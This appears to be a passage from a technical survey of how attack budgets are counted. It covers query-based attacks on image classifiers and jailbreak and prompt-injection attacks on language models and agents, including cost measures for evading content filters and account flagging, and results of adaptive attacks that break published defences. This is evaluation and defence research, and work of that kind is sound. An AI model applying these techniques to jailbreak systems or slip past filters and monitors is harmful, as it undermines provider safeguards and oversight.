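| Attack | What the attacker sees | Required result | Queries per image | Success |
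|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | All scores | Any wrong label | Up to about 384,000 | 88.9% |
| Ilyas and colleagues | All scores | A chosen wrong label | Median 11,550 | 99.2% |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Top label and its score | A chosen wrong label | Median 49,624 | 93.6% |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Label only | A chosen wrong label | Median 2.7 million | 90% |
| Square Attack | All scores | Any wrong label | Median 24, limit 10,000 | 99.7% |

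All five rows concern Inception-v3, but they can't be ranked against each other because forcing a chosen label is much harder than causing any mistake, and ZOO uses a different measure of how much the image changed. The table omits the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump because their main results are distances from the original image at a given number of queries.

Average query counts can also mislead, since researchers usually calculate them over successful attacks only. In one of Andriushchenko and colleagues' comparisons on Inception-v3, Square Attack averaged 1,100 queries and a rival attack, SimBA, averaged 651. But SimBA failed on 35.5% of the images and Square Attack on 7.1%, so Square Attack's average included many hard images that SimBA's average left out. On the images where every attack in the comparison succeeded, Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA 647.

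An attacker can avoid queries by preparing the image on a substitute model and hoping that it also fools the target. The query count is then zero, although training the substitute may take a lot of computation. Such attacks are less reliable than those that query the target. Ilyas and colleagues cite one against a commercial classifier in which only 18% of the images received the label the attacker chose, and Brendel and colleagues report that one defence stopped nearly all such attacks in a 2017 contest.

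### One classifier under three caps

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright measured how close three label-only attacks came to the original image after 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 queries. The table gives their results for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes. Each figure is the median, over 1,000 images, of the largest change to any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
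|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 0.127 | 0.105 | 0.019 |
| Opt | 0.128 | 0.096 | 0.073 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.023 | 0.008 | 0.005 |

A common tolerance is 8/255, or about 0.031. If the median perturbation is above the tolerance, the attack has broken fewer than half of the images. A tester who capped the Boundary Attack at 5,000 queries would therefore report an attack success rate below 50%, while one who allowed 20,000 would report a rate above 50% for the same classifier. HopSkipJump broke around 70% of the images with 1,000 queries, so the apparent robustness at 5,000 queries came from a slow attack and a low cap.

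The query cap can also change which attack looks better. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photos in 1,000 classes, Opt was well ahead of the Boundary Attack at 5,000 queries, with a median distance of 13.9 against 32.0. At 20,000 queries the Boundary Attack was ahead, with a median of 2.7 against 5.3. These distances combine the changes to all pixels, so they are on a different scale.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright capped their attacks at 25,000 queries per image because of limited computing resources, but they also argue that low caps are realistic. Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests per minute at the time. At that rate, 2.7 million queries would take 25 hours, and 1,000 would take about half a minute.

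### A standard allowance

In 2019, Andriushchenko and colleagues described 10,000 queries per image as the standard budget in the literature. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) went further and standardised the whole test, in response to a series of defences that had looked strong in their inventors' own tests but failed against better attacks. Its method, AutoAttack, combines three white-box attacks with Square Attack and has no settings for the tester to tune. Square Attack gets one run of 5,000 queries per image, and each run of a white-box attack gets 100 steps.

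Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it found lower accuracy under attack than the original paper had reported, and for 13 classifiers the difference was more than ten percentage points. They recommended it as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. The Square Attack paper, for example, had reported 50 runs of up to 20,000 queries each, aimed at getting the lowest possible accuracy on two well-studied models. This amounts to as many as a million queries per image, 200 times the limit in AutoAttack.

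AutoAttack became the basis of RobustBench, a public leaderboard that covered more than 120 defended models by 2022, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). The leaderboard lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack next to the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved. Listing both is sensible because the first figure allows comparison at the same budget, and the second corrects it when someone finds a better attack. Researchers have continued to develop label-only attacks that need fewer queries, and *ADBA* (2024) still evaluates them by their success rate at a small number of queries.

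Croce and Hein also found that an attack should take its budget into account from the start. The usual white-box attack takes steps of fixed size and stops improving after a few, so a tester who allows 1,000 steps may learn little more than one who allows 50. Their version explores with large steps first and then takes smaller ones, on a schedule that stretches to fit the budget. With a larger budget, it makes slower progress early on but ends with a better result. A tester who stops a 1,000-step run after 100 steps will therefore underestimate what the attack can do with a budget of 100. To plot the attack's results accurately across budgets, the tester has to run it separately at each one.

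### When some queries cost more than others

Counting queries makes sense if they all cost the same. But image classifiers often serve as filters, for instance to keep pornography off a social network. An attacker who uploads harmless photos to such a site attracts no attention, while one whose uploads keep setting off the filter may lose the account. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore propose this measure:

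cost = Q_total · c_0 + Q_flagged · c_flagged

An attacker's total cost depends on Q_total, the number of queries, and Q_flagged, the number that the filter marks as bad. Each query costs c_0, and each flagged query costs an additional c_flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues guess from Facebook's and Twitter's published rules that a flag costs an attacker 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary upload.

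Existing attacks do badly on this measure. In tests on ImageNet, the filter would have flagged at least half of their queries, and 84% of the Boundary Attack's. This is because label-only attacks learn by testing points on both sides of the boundary, and the filter flags those on one side.

An attacker can reduce the number of flags by approaching the boundary more cautiously. Debenedetti and colleagues compare this to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall while breaking as few eggs as possible. Halving the range each time takes the fewest drops but breaks an egg on about half of them. Going up one floor at a time breaks only one egg but may take a drop from every floor. With two eggs, one can go up several floors at a time until the first egg breaks, then search the last interval floor by floor.

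Suppose that the attacker has to locate the boundary among 1,000 possible positions and that an ordinary query costs 1. The cheapest method then depends on the price of a flag:

| Search method | Queries | Flags | Cost if a flag adds 10 | If it adds 100 | If it adds 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving the range | About 10 | About 5 | 60 | 510 | 50,010 |
| Large jumps, then single steps | Up to about 63 | 2 | 83 | 263 | 20,063 |
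| Single steps | Up to 1,000 | 1 | 1,010 | 1,100 | 11,000 |

Debenedetti and colleagues rebuilt several attacks along these lines and tested one, a modified version of RayS, on a commercial detector of sexual images. The original RayS needed 225 queries, 172 of which were flagged, while the modified version needed 311, with 79 flagged. The original is more efficient by total queries, but the modified version does better under the formula once a flag adds about as much to the total as an ordinary query. If a site restricted accounts after seven violations, the original would use up 25 accounts and the modified version 12. This calculation is hypothetical because the detector charged the same for every query and penalized no one.

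Flags were much harder to reduce for attacks that limit the total change across all pixels. The version with the fewest flags cut them by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 compared with HopSkipJump, but it needed hundreds of times as many queries, and about 1,400 times as many in one test. Debenedetti and colleagues concede that such attacks are probably impractical unless flags are extremely expensive.

Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) address this weakness in *Rewriting the Budget*. If a site allows ten violations per account, an attack that makes a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones may lose ten accounts to the flags. But if the site also limits each account to 2,400 posts per day and the attacker opens a new account at each daily limit, the unflagged queries, which supposedly take fewer resources, would need about 400 accounts.

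The method therefore takes as an input the number of unflagged queries an attacker would make to avoid one flagged query. When it searches for the boundary, it uses this number to decide how to divide the remaining range. It halves the range if the number is one and moves in single steps if the number is infinite. When it estimates a gradient, it moves the test points away from the boundary into the unflagged region, and gives the rarer flagged answers more weight to compensate.

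At a ratio of 1,000 to 1 and a total budget of 250,000, the full method roughly halved the median distance that an existing attack, GeoDA, reached on two models, from 10.8 to 5.8 and from 9.8 to 4.4. That budget allows only about 500 queries if half of them are flagged. At a ratio of 2 to 1, most of the gains were small, and on one model GeoDA did slightly worse. Salmani and colleagues had to assume that the boundary is roughly flat near the image, which may not hold for every classifier.

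Neither cost formula covers defences that look at a user's query history. Query-based attacks tend to send long series of nearly identical images, so a site can compare new uploads with earlier ones and block accounts that send such series, even if no single image looks bad. The cautious attacks would presumably lose some of their advantage against such a defence, because they replace a few flagged queries with many similar unflagged ones. Debenedetti and colleagues leave this case out but suggest that their measure could be extended to it. For ordinary filters, they recommend that researchers report total and flagged queries separately, so that readers can decide how to weight each.

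### What carries over to language models

Language-model evaluators can adopt the image papers' practice of plotting success against queries, as some system cards already do in a small way by reporting results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts. They could also state what the attacker sees as explicitly as the image papers do. In Ilyas and colleagues' tests, hiding the classifier's scores raised the median number of queries more than 200-fold. For a chatbot, it may matter in the same way whether the attacker sees the probabilities of possible next words, the model's reasoning, or only a final refusal.

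Unequal query costs also matter for jailbreaks. If a provider suspends accounts after a few blocked requests, an attack like Best-of-N, with up to 10,000 attempts per goal, could cost far more than the price of its tokens. Salmani and colleagues think their search method might also improve jailbreaks, but expect difficulties because text is discrete. An attacker can blend two images in any proportion, but there is usually no prompt halfway between two others.

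Random outputs change how an attacker uses a query budget. An ordinary image classifier always gives the same answer for the same image, so repeating a query is wasteful. A language model that refuses a request may comply when the same request is repeated, as Nguyen and colleagues found with Llama 2, so part of the budget goes to drawing new responses rather than gaining information. Randomness also interferes with gradient estimates. Brendel and colleagues point out that adding random elements to a classifier severely disrupts attacks that compare scores, since these rely on very small differences.

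Success is also easier to define for images. A program can check the classifier's label and the size of the change to the image, so additional queries don't add failed attacks wrongly counted as successes, as they do with a fallible judge.

The query counts in this research come from programs that start with no prior knowledge and learn a little from each answer. A person attacking a chatbot may think for a day between queries and use ideas from earlier attacks on other models. Skill made a large difference in FAR.AI's tests on Grok 4.5, so an expert limited to 100 queries can probably achieve far more than a random search with the same limit.

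## Counting calls, tokens, computation or money

An attack on an image classifier consists mostly of queries to the classifier, so a query count covers most of the work. Many attacks on language models also use a second model to write the prompts, or compute gradients on a copy of the target, and a count of calls to the target leaves out this work. Evaluators have therefore tried other units, including tokens, money and FLOPs (floating-point operations, the usual measure of computation).

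### Equal limits on target calls

*Fair ASR*, from August 2026, gives every attack the same limit of k target calls per request. Every answer the target generates counts towards the limit, including refusals and practice rounds. The paper reports the attack success rate within that limit (ASR@k) and the average number of target calls, with attacker calls reported separately. In the average, a request that succeeds on the third call counts as three, and one that never succeeds counts as k.

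The researchers ran 11 black-box attacks on GPT-4o and four open-weight models, with a limit of 100 calls. Three attacks go through a fixed list of handwritten templates, one is Best-of-N, and the other seven use an attacker model.

One of those seven, TAP, searches a tree of possible prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B, it broke 60.5% of 200 requests within five calls, against 43.5% for Best-of-N. Within 100 calls, Best-of-N led 96.0% to 91.5%. The second gap is nine requests and could be chance, but the same reversal appears in the average over all five targets on another test set. There, TAP led 36.4% to 27.2% at five calls, the two tied at 30 calls, and Best-of-N led 78.6% to 71.6% at 100. Feng and colleagues' account of goals that differ in difficulty explains how such curves can cross.

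TAP's early lead also depends on attacker calls, which Best-of-N does not use. On Llama-3.1-8B and the second test set, TAP averaged about 7 attacker calls per request with a limit of two target calls, and about 17 with a limit of eight. If an attacker call counts the same as a target call, Best-of-N could make roughly a dozen more attempts for the same total, and TAP's lead at five calls might disappear.

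ReNeLLM, in which an attacker model rewrites the request and places it in a new scenario, clearly did best by target calls alone. It succeeded on 98.7% of the 200 requests on average and needed only 3.9 target calls. But a filter checks whether each rewritten prompt still counts as harmful, and if it doesn't, the attacker model has to try again. The table shows the resources this used on Llama-3.1-8B.

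| Requests broken | Attack | Limit on target calls | Average attacker calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 60% | ReNeLLM | 1 | 17.5 |
| At least 60% | PAIR | 13 | 7.1 |
| At least 90% | ReNeLLM | 4 | 30.3 |
| At least 90% | Rainbow Teaming | 82 | 20.0 |

Neither column includes the filter's own calls, so ReNeLLM's total number of calls is higher still. The number of attacker calls also varies with the set-up. With a different attacker model, target and test set, ReNeLLM reached 60% with one target call and 3.8 attacker calls, about as many attacker calls as PAIR.

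The researchers removed the filter and made some other changes to create ReCode, an attack that makes exactly one attacker call per target call. With a limit of 20, ReCode succeeded on 85% of requests to GPT-5 (2025) and averaged 7.2 calls of each kind. ReNeLLM succeeded on 31% and averaged 26 attacker calls.

Handwritten templates do well under both counts. CodeAttack, a set of eight templates, succeeded on an average of 90.7% of requests with no attacker calls. *Fair ASR* acknowledges that neither count includes the time people spent writing the templates.

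### The cost of one step in FLOPs

*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model* (2024) had already reported total FLOPs in order to compare jailbreaks independently of hardware. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, used the same unit to compare models as well as attacks. They start from a standard approximation for one forward pass:

FLOPs ≈ 2 · N · L

N is the number of parameters in the model and L is the number of tokens it processes. The factor of 2 stands for one multiplication and one addition per parameter per token. A backward pass, which computes gradients, takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass.

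They apply this to three attacks. In a template attack, each step puts the request into one of eight ready-made disguises, the target answers and a judge model reads the answer:

template step = 2 · N_target · L_answer + 2 · N_judge · L_judge

PAIR, the rewriting attack, adds an attacker model:

rewriting step = template step + 2 · N_attacker · L_attacker

GCG, the gradient attack, also tries out 128 possible changes to the prompt at each step and computes a gradient, which together cost about as much as 131 forward passes:

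gradient step = template step + 131 · 2 · N_target · L_prompt

The following figures give the computation for each part, assuming a target and a judge with 8 billion parameters each and lengths in the middle of the ranges that Ehghaghi and colleagues state. One TFLOP is 10^12 FLOPs.

| Part of the step | Calculation | TFLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Target's answer | 2 × 8 billion × 250 tokens | 4 |
| Judge | 2 × 8 billion × 2,000 tokens | 32 |
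| GCG's search | 131 × 2 × 8 billion × 100 tokens | 210 |

A template step therefore takes 36 TFLOPs and a gradient step takes 246, or 6.8 times as much. A rewriting step takes 43 TFLOPs if PAIR's attacker model, which has 7 billion parameters, processes 500 tokens.

These figures do not match the published results. For one 8-billion-parameter model, Ehghaghi and colleagues report that breaking half of the requests took 9.2 TFLOPs per request with templates and 59.3 with GCG. An attack takes at least one step, so the totals should be at least 36 TFLOPs with templates and 246 with GCG. Using the shortest lengths in the stated ranges lowers these minimums only to 32 and 199.

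Both published totals are about a quarter of what the formulas predict. The paper describes the stated lengths as token counts, but they may be in characters, since an English token is about four characters long. The length given for the judge's input does look too large to be in tokens, because the program cut each request and answer to a combined 2,500 characters before the judge saw them. The ratio between the two attacks is nearly the same in the results (6.4) as in the formulas (6.8), so ratios are safer to use than absolute figures.

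### Which models cost more to break

To draw a *risk-compute curve*, Ehghaghi and colleagues run an attack with limits from one to ten steps. For each limit, they plot the share of requests on which the attack succeeds against the average FLOPs spent per request. They count FLOPs for each request only until the attack succeeds. The table gives the average compute per request, in TFLOPs as published, at the lowest limit where the attack succeeded on at least half of 200 requests. The ASR after ten steps is in brackets.

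| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, before safety training | 59 (100%) | 11 (100%) | 9 (100%) |
| after supervised fine-tuning | not reached (31%) | not reached (42%) | 52 (50%) |
| after preference training | 521 (52%) | 80 (75%) | 41 (67%) |
| after reinforcement learning | 504 (54%) | 72 (79%) | 26 (90%) |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20 (99%) | 16 (99%) | 8 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 174 (81%) | 34 (97%) | 13 (98%) |
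| Qwen2.5 7B | 400 (73%) | 39 (97%) | 23 (94%) |
| Qwen3-4B | not reached (36%) | 31 (98%) | 21 (86%) |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189 (67%) | 45 (75%) | 25 (83%) |

GCG used the most computation of any attack on every model, even though it ran for only ten steps with 128 candidates each, about 1/200 of the forward passes in a default run. "Not reached" in the GCG column therefore doesn't mean that a complete GCG attack would fail.

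The four Tulu rows follow one model through its training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, made it much harder to break. The next two stages, training on comparisons between answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions, undid part of this. Ehghaghi and colleagues suspect that the comparisons included too few attacks and that rewards for correct solutions weakened refusals. The ASR alone gives the same order, but the FLOPs also measure how much the attacker's computation changed. Reinforcement learning reduced it by more than a third for the template attack and barely changed it for GCG.

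Ehghaghi and colleagues also conclude that larger models are much better protected against GCG but not against templates. The cost of breaking half the requests rose 20-fold for GCG from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, but only 2.8-fold for templates.

However, much of this difference comes from the judge, which has 8 billion parameters whatever the target's size. Based on the stated lengths, the judge accounts for over 99% of the computation in a template step against the 0.5B model. A template step against the 7B model therefore takes only 1.1 times as much computation, although the target is 14 times as large. Without the judge, computation would have risen roughly 58-fold for GCG and 35-fold for templates. Attackers who read the answers themselves don't need a judge model, so this smaller gap is probably closer to what a real attacker would face. The ASR still supports a weaker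 version of the conclusion, because it fell from 99% to 73% for GCG and only to 94% for templates.

The last two rows compare models of the same size, so the difference can't come from the judge. SafeRL had extra safety training by reinforcement learning, which raised the computation needed for PAIR by 43% and for templates by 16%. But GCG, which never broke half of the requests on the ordinary model, did so on SafeRL with 189 TFLOPs. SafeRL's training used attacks in natural language, while GCG produces odd strings of tokens, which may be why the training didn't carry over. It is less clear why the model became weaker against GCG.

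Even against PAIR, SafeRL held up better than the ordinary model only when the attacker used a lot of computation. With little computation, the ordinary model held up better. SafeRL's protection also varied by subject. With template attacks, getting the model to comply with half of the requests took about five times as much computation for harassment as for cybercrime.

### Fitted curves and cost per success

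Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, also measured attacks in FLOPs. They compared gradient-type optimization, rewriting, repeated sampling and genetic algorithms, and fitted a saturating exponential to each attack's success score. In its simplest form, such a curve is:

success(C) = S_max · (1 − e^(−C/C_0))

C is the computation spent, S_max is the ceiling, and C_0 is the computation that takes the attack 63% of the way to that ceiling. Suppose one attack has a ceiling of 60% and a C_0 of 10 TFLOPs, and another has a ceiling of 90% and a C_0 of 100 TFLOPs. The first leads by 38% to 9% at 10 TFLOPs but trails by 60% to 78% at 200 TFLOPs. Unlike Feng and colleagues' law, this curve can level off below 100%.

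Wang and colleagues found that attacks based on prompting tended to be the most efficient, which agrees with Ehghaghi and colleagues' finding that PAIR and templates needed few resources. The prompting attacks also improved the prompt more effectively than the other kind when both started from the same state. Misinformation was typically easier to obtain than other harmful content, so the mix of requests in a test set affects the measured use of resources.

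A simpler summary is resource use per success, which is the average use per goal divided by the ASR. With a limit of 100 calls, TAP averaged 16.2 target calls per goal on Llama-3.1-8B and succeeded on 91.5% of requests, or 17.7 calls per success. Best-of-N succeeded on more requests under the same limit but used 28.5 calls per success.

The number of attempts per success may also depend on where the evaluator stops. If every attempt had the same chance p of success, the average would be 1/p at any limit. When goals differ in difficulty, a higher limit adds successes that take more attempts. In the earlier invented example with α = 0.6 and β = 5.4, the average is 10 attempts per success at a limit of k = 1, 15 at k = 10 and 37 at k = 100.

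In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) divide the effort of attacking a defended model by the effort of attacking the same model without the defence. They tested a model trained to assess the whole conversation before each reply, using seven attacks that spread a request over several turns or refine it repeatedly. They measured effort in turns for some attacks and in attempts or search rounds for others. The unit cancels out of the ratio, so they could compare defences against each attack, but not the total effort each attack required.

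The ratios for the defence ranged from 3.1 to 122. The highest was for the ICON attack, whose attack success rate (ASR) fell from 86.7% to 1.7%. With 120 goals, 1.7% is two successes, and two more would have roughly halved the ratio. The defence clearly made ICON much less effective, but two successes are too few to estimate the ratio reliably.

### Whether exposure matters more than computation

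Counting FLOPs puts gradient steps, attacker calls and target calls on one scale. Ehghaghi and colleagues add that FLOPs can be converted into energy, time or money for a given machine. But *Fair ASR* points out that outsiders generally can't calculate the FLOPs of closed models. It also argues that attacks using equal computation can send very different numbers of requests to the target, and each request to a hosted model could trigger a rate limit, a warning or an account suspension.

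An attacker can run GCG on a downloaded model, where no provider is watching, and then send the finished prompt to a hosted one. Ehghaghi and colleagues simulated this by preparing prompts on Qwen2.5 0.5B and sending them to Qwen3-8B, which stood in for a closed model. The attack succeeded on 15% of requests within ten steps. Counting target calls would leave out nearly all of the work behind that result, while counting FLOPs would treat the private search as if it carried the same risk of detection as calls to the provider.

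The unit can also change how an attacker should proceed. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) considers an attacker who makes n random variations of a prompt and draws m answers to each. A variation that fails once is more likely to fail again, so an attacker with a limited number of calls to the target model should use a new variation every time. But a model can process a prompt once and reuse the result for several answers. If processing a variation takes as much computation as generating r answers, the whole attack takes as much as generating n · (r + m) answers.

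In one fitted example with r = 1, where creating a variation takes as much computation as drawing an answer, the strategy that uses the least computation draws about four answers per variation. With enough computation for 100 answers, an attacker using this strategy can try 20 variations and draw 80 answers. Drawing one answer per variation would give 50 answers. The strategy that uses computation most efficiently therefore makes 60% more calls to the target.

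Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, responded to the FLOPs approach in October with a score that falls as exposure rises. A failure scores 0, and a success scores:

1 − 0.2 · (K/N)²

K is the number of target calls after the first, and N is the maximum. On Zephyr-7B, an older open model, PAIR had an attack success rate of 60% and a single-step persuasion attack had 61%. After the discount, PAIR's score fell to 48%, while the persuasion attack's stayed at 61%.

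This formula measures exposure poorly, though the idea behind it is reasonable. It uses each attack's own maximum, so 20 calls by PAIR reduce the score as much as 250 steps by GCG, which may run on the attacker's own machine. PAIR's score also fell by exactly a fifth, the largest possible discount, on all three models, so the discount doesn't reflect how early PAIR's successes came. Menon and Cheng leave open how well providers detect repeated calls.

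Counting the calls that a provider blocks, as Debenedetti and colleagues do for image filters, would be more direct. *Fair ASR* has the necessary figures for two versions of ReCode, each tested on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 100 requests. The full version succeeded on 46 requests and made 1,580 calls, 40.4% of which the service blocked. A simpler version succeeded on 57 and made 1,198 calls, 15.1% of which were blocked. Per success, the full version needed 1.6 times as many calls but had over four times as many blocked (about 14 against 3). If blocked calls lead to suspensions, the total number of calls greatly understates the simpler version's advantage.

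### Tokens and prices

Token counts are easier to obtain than FLOPs for closed models, because providers bill by the token and so have to report them. Under the formula 2NL, a single model's FLOPs are proportional to its tokens, so both units rank attacks on it in the same order. Unlike call counts, token counts also reflect prompt length.

Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, studied an attack that adds long, harmless text to a request. They found that with a budget of 10,000 tokens per request, adding about 1,000 tokens worked best, which allowed nine attempts. With 50,000 tokens, the best length was about 10,000, which allowed only five. Without the added text, the same budgets would allow 100 and 500 attempts. A test that gave every attack five calls would therefore give the 10,000-token prompts about 100 times as many tokens as the prompts without added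 text.

Shah and colleagues' calculation may still favour long prompts. They estimated each request's chance of success, p, from 100 runs and applied the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k for k attempts. Feng and colleagues found that this simpler method gives estimates that are too low. The error matters most for short prompts, which get the most attempts. The token count also leaves out the computation needed to write the added text, though a small model can do that with little computation.

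Calls to different models can be added together in money, but the total depends on the models' prices. In *Fair ASR*, PAIR makes one attacker call per target call, so if it averages 7.1 attacker calls at 60% success, it also makes about 7.1 target calls. The next table compares PAIR with ReNeLLM at two invented prices for a target call, with the price of an attacker call set to 1.

| Price of a target call | PAIR | ReNeLLM |
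|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 18 |
| 10 | 79 | 27 |

PAIR is cheaper than ReNeLLM unless a target call costs more than about 1.7 times as much as an attacker call. An evaluation on a small open model could therefore find PAIR cheaper, even though ReNeLLM would be cheaper against an expensive model if the numbers of calls stayed the same. The ranking by FLOPs would also reverse, because a larger target uses more computation per call.

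In older measurements on Vicuna reported in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), PAIR took 34 seconds and cost $0.026 in fees per request, while GCG took 1.8 hours on a specialized processor. If such a processor rents for $2 an hour, GCG costs $3.60, or about 140 times as much. By Ehghaghi and colleagues' formulas, a single GCG step costs only about six times as much as a PAIR step, but a default GCG run has 500 steps.

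### Which question each unit answers

Target calls are the best unit for measuring how much an outsider can get from a hosted model before the provider intervenes, especially if evaluators count blocked calls separately. If the attacker has downloaded the weights, no provider can intervene, and FLOPs are a better measure of effort. FLOPs also let evaluators compare open models of different sizes, provided they don't count the computation used by their own judge as part of the attack.

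Tokens are most useful for studying how an attacker should divide a fixed token budget for one model, for instance between a few long prompts and many short ones. Money is the natural unit for judging whether an attack is worth its cost, and it is the only one of the four units that can include the wages of people who write templates. But prices change for reasons unrelated to safety. If a provider halved its prices, a jailbreak would cost fewer dollars even though the model was no easier to break.

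Evaluators don't have to choose one unit in advance. If they record the target calls, blocked calls, attacker calls and tokens for each request, and the point at which the attack first succeeded, readers can calculate the budget used in whichever unit suits them. For closed models, readers can calculate FLOPs only if the developer discloses how much computation an answer takes.

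## Telling a larger budget apart from a better-adapted attack

A record of an attack's calls and tokens doesn't include how much the attacker knew about the defence. Stronger evaluations usually increase both the attacker's budget and this knowledge, so if the attack success rate rises from 2% to 96%, the cause could be the extra attempts, the extra knowledge or the combination. The remedy depends on the cause. A limit on requests per account helps against an attacker who needs many attempts, but does little against one who understands the defence well enough to succeed in a few.

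The budget is what the attacker may spend, which in this section mostly means attempts. Adaptation is whatever fits the attack to a particular defence. It can come from advance knowledge, such as reading the paper that describes a filter, or from feedback, where the attacker uses the target's response to revise the next attempt. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, call attacks "adaptive" if people design them against one defence, and "adapting" if they adjust themselves using signals from the target. Feedback is hard to separate from budget because it comes from attempts, and an attacker with only one attempt can't use any.

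### An experiment that would separate them

A clean experiment would run the same attacker model against the same defence under four conditions: few or many attempts, each with and without feedback. The table gives invented attack success rates for three imaginary defences.

| Defence | 10 attempts, no feedback | 10 attempts, feedback | 200 attempts, no feedback | 200 attempts, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
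| A | 5% | 7% | 80% | 83% |
| B | 5% | 75% | 12% | 85% |
| C | 5% | 8% | 12% | 90% |

The three defences fail for different reasons, but an evaluation that compared only the first and last columns would find them about equally weak. A fails because of repetition, so a cap on attempts would protect it. B fails once the attacker has seen a few responses, so a cap of ten attempts is nearly useless, and its developer might do better to reveal less when the system refuses. C fails only when the attacker has both many attempts and feedback. The effect of feedback on C therefore depends on the number of attempts, adding 3 points at 10 attempts and 78 points at 200.

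To measure the effect of advance knowledge as well, researchers would have to run every condition twice, once with an attacker who has read a description of the defence and once with one who hasn't. They would also need about 390 goals per condition to reliably tell a 40% success rate from a 50% one, if the conditions use different goals. The tests below mostly have between 50 and 100.

### Twelve defences under stronger attack

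In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) changed both the attack budget and how well the attacks were adapted to each defence at the same time. They tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero, and achieved rates above 90% against most of them.

Their learning attack trains an attacker model by reinforcement learning, with 32 sessions of five rounds, or 160 attempts, for each test case. After each round the attacker model received the response and a score, and training updated its weights across sessions. The model was also given the methodology section of the paper that introduced the defence. The attack succeeded on 98% of goals against RPO, an optimised protective prompt, and on 100% against circuit breakers. It succeeded in every case tested against StruQ, which trains a model to ignore injected instructions.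 Data Sentinel, which checks whether suspicious text makes a model fail to repeat a secret key, also failed to stop it.

To attack AI agents, Nasr and colleagues mostly used a search with up to 800 queries per scenario. A language model was given earlier attacks with their results and scores, and proposed eight new ones at a time. The next table compares this search with a fixed attack template from AgentDojo, a public test of prompt injection. The medians cover only successful searches.

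| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, template | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | Median queries | GPT-5 Mini, search | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% | 73.5 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% | 38 |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% | 81 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% | 82 |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% | 45 |
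| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% | 76 |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% | 110 |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching change the prompt to emphasise the user's request. The next four are filters. MELON runs the model a second time on a harmless dummy task and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions both times.

The design compares the first column of the invented table with the last, so it can't separate the effect of budget from that of adaptation. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether the defences could be broken at all, so they assumed an attacker with ample computation. Their results still contain some clues about the causes.

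The large budget seems to have mattered less than one might expect. With Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Pro, half of the successful searches needed at most 14 queries. At eight attacks per batch, that allows about one round of feedback. Most searches levelled off after 100 to 200 queries. Long adaptation can't explain such quick successes either, and the search still beat the template by 100% to 30% on the undefended model, where there was no defence to adapt to. I suspect a third cause, that the template was a bad attack. It used the same wording in every scenario, while the search had a capable model write an attack for each one.

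The template also succeeded on 0% of scenarios against GPT-5 Mini with no defence, so a developer who added a filter to that model and measured 0% could not tell from that result whether the filter had any effect.

The MELON results are the best evidence on how much it helps an attacker to know the defence in advance. With Llama-3.3-70B as the underlying model, the template succeeded 23% of the time. The search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about MELON, and 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked. Most of the increase therefore required no knowledge of the defence, but the last 19 points matter to anyone relying on keeping the defence secret.

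A defence can also slow an attacker down without much changing the final success rate. MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained to resist injections, allowed 2% of attacks in its developers' test. The search raised this to 96%, close to the original Llama's 100%, but needed a median of 37 queries rather than 14. An evaluation capped at 14 queries would have shown attacks succeeding in half of the scenarios on the original and clearly fewer on MetaSecAlign.

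### Hundreds of people against one search

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Together, the participants solved all 29 scenarios that the search also attempted, while the search solved 69%. Nasr and colleagues take this as evidence that human red-teaming is still a valuable complement to automated attacks.

That may well be true, but the participants also had a much larger budget than the search. A scenario counted as solved if any participant solved it, and up to several hundred people tried each one. The search got one run per scenario, with no restarts. If 300 people each had only a 1% chance of solving a scenario, at least one of them would succeed about 95% of the time.

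The same problem affects the claim that people needed fewer queries. Nasr and colleagues note that the best participant used as few as 50 queries, a figure that appears to leave out everyone else's. If 300 people make 50 queries each, the total is 15,000.

Comparing the search with individuals is fairer, and it nearly eliminates the gap. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best solved 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two solved fewer than the search. Even this comparison isn't equal, because people put different amounts of effort into different scenarios.

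The two sides also had different information. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it worked, but nobody told them that a defence might be present. Collectively, they still broke every defence, so a large enough crowd may not need to know how a defence works.

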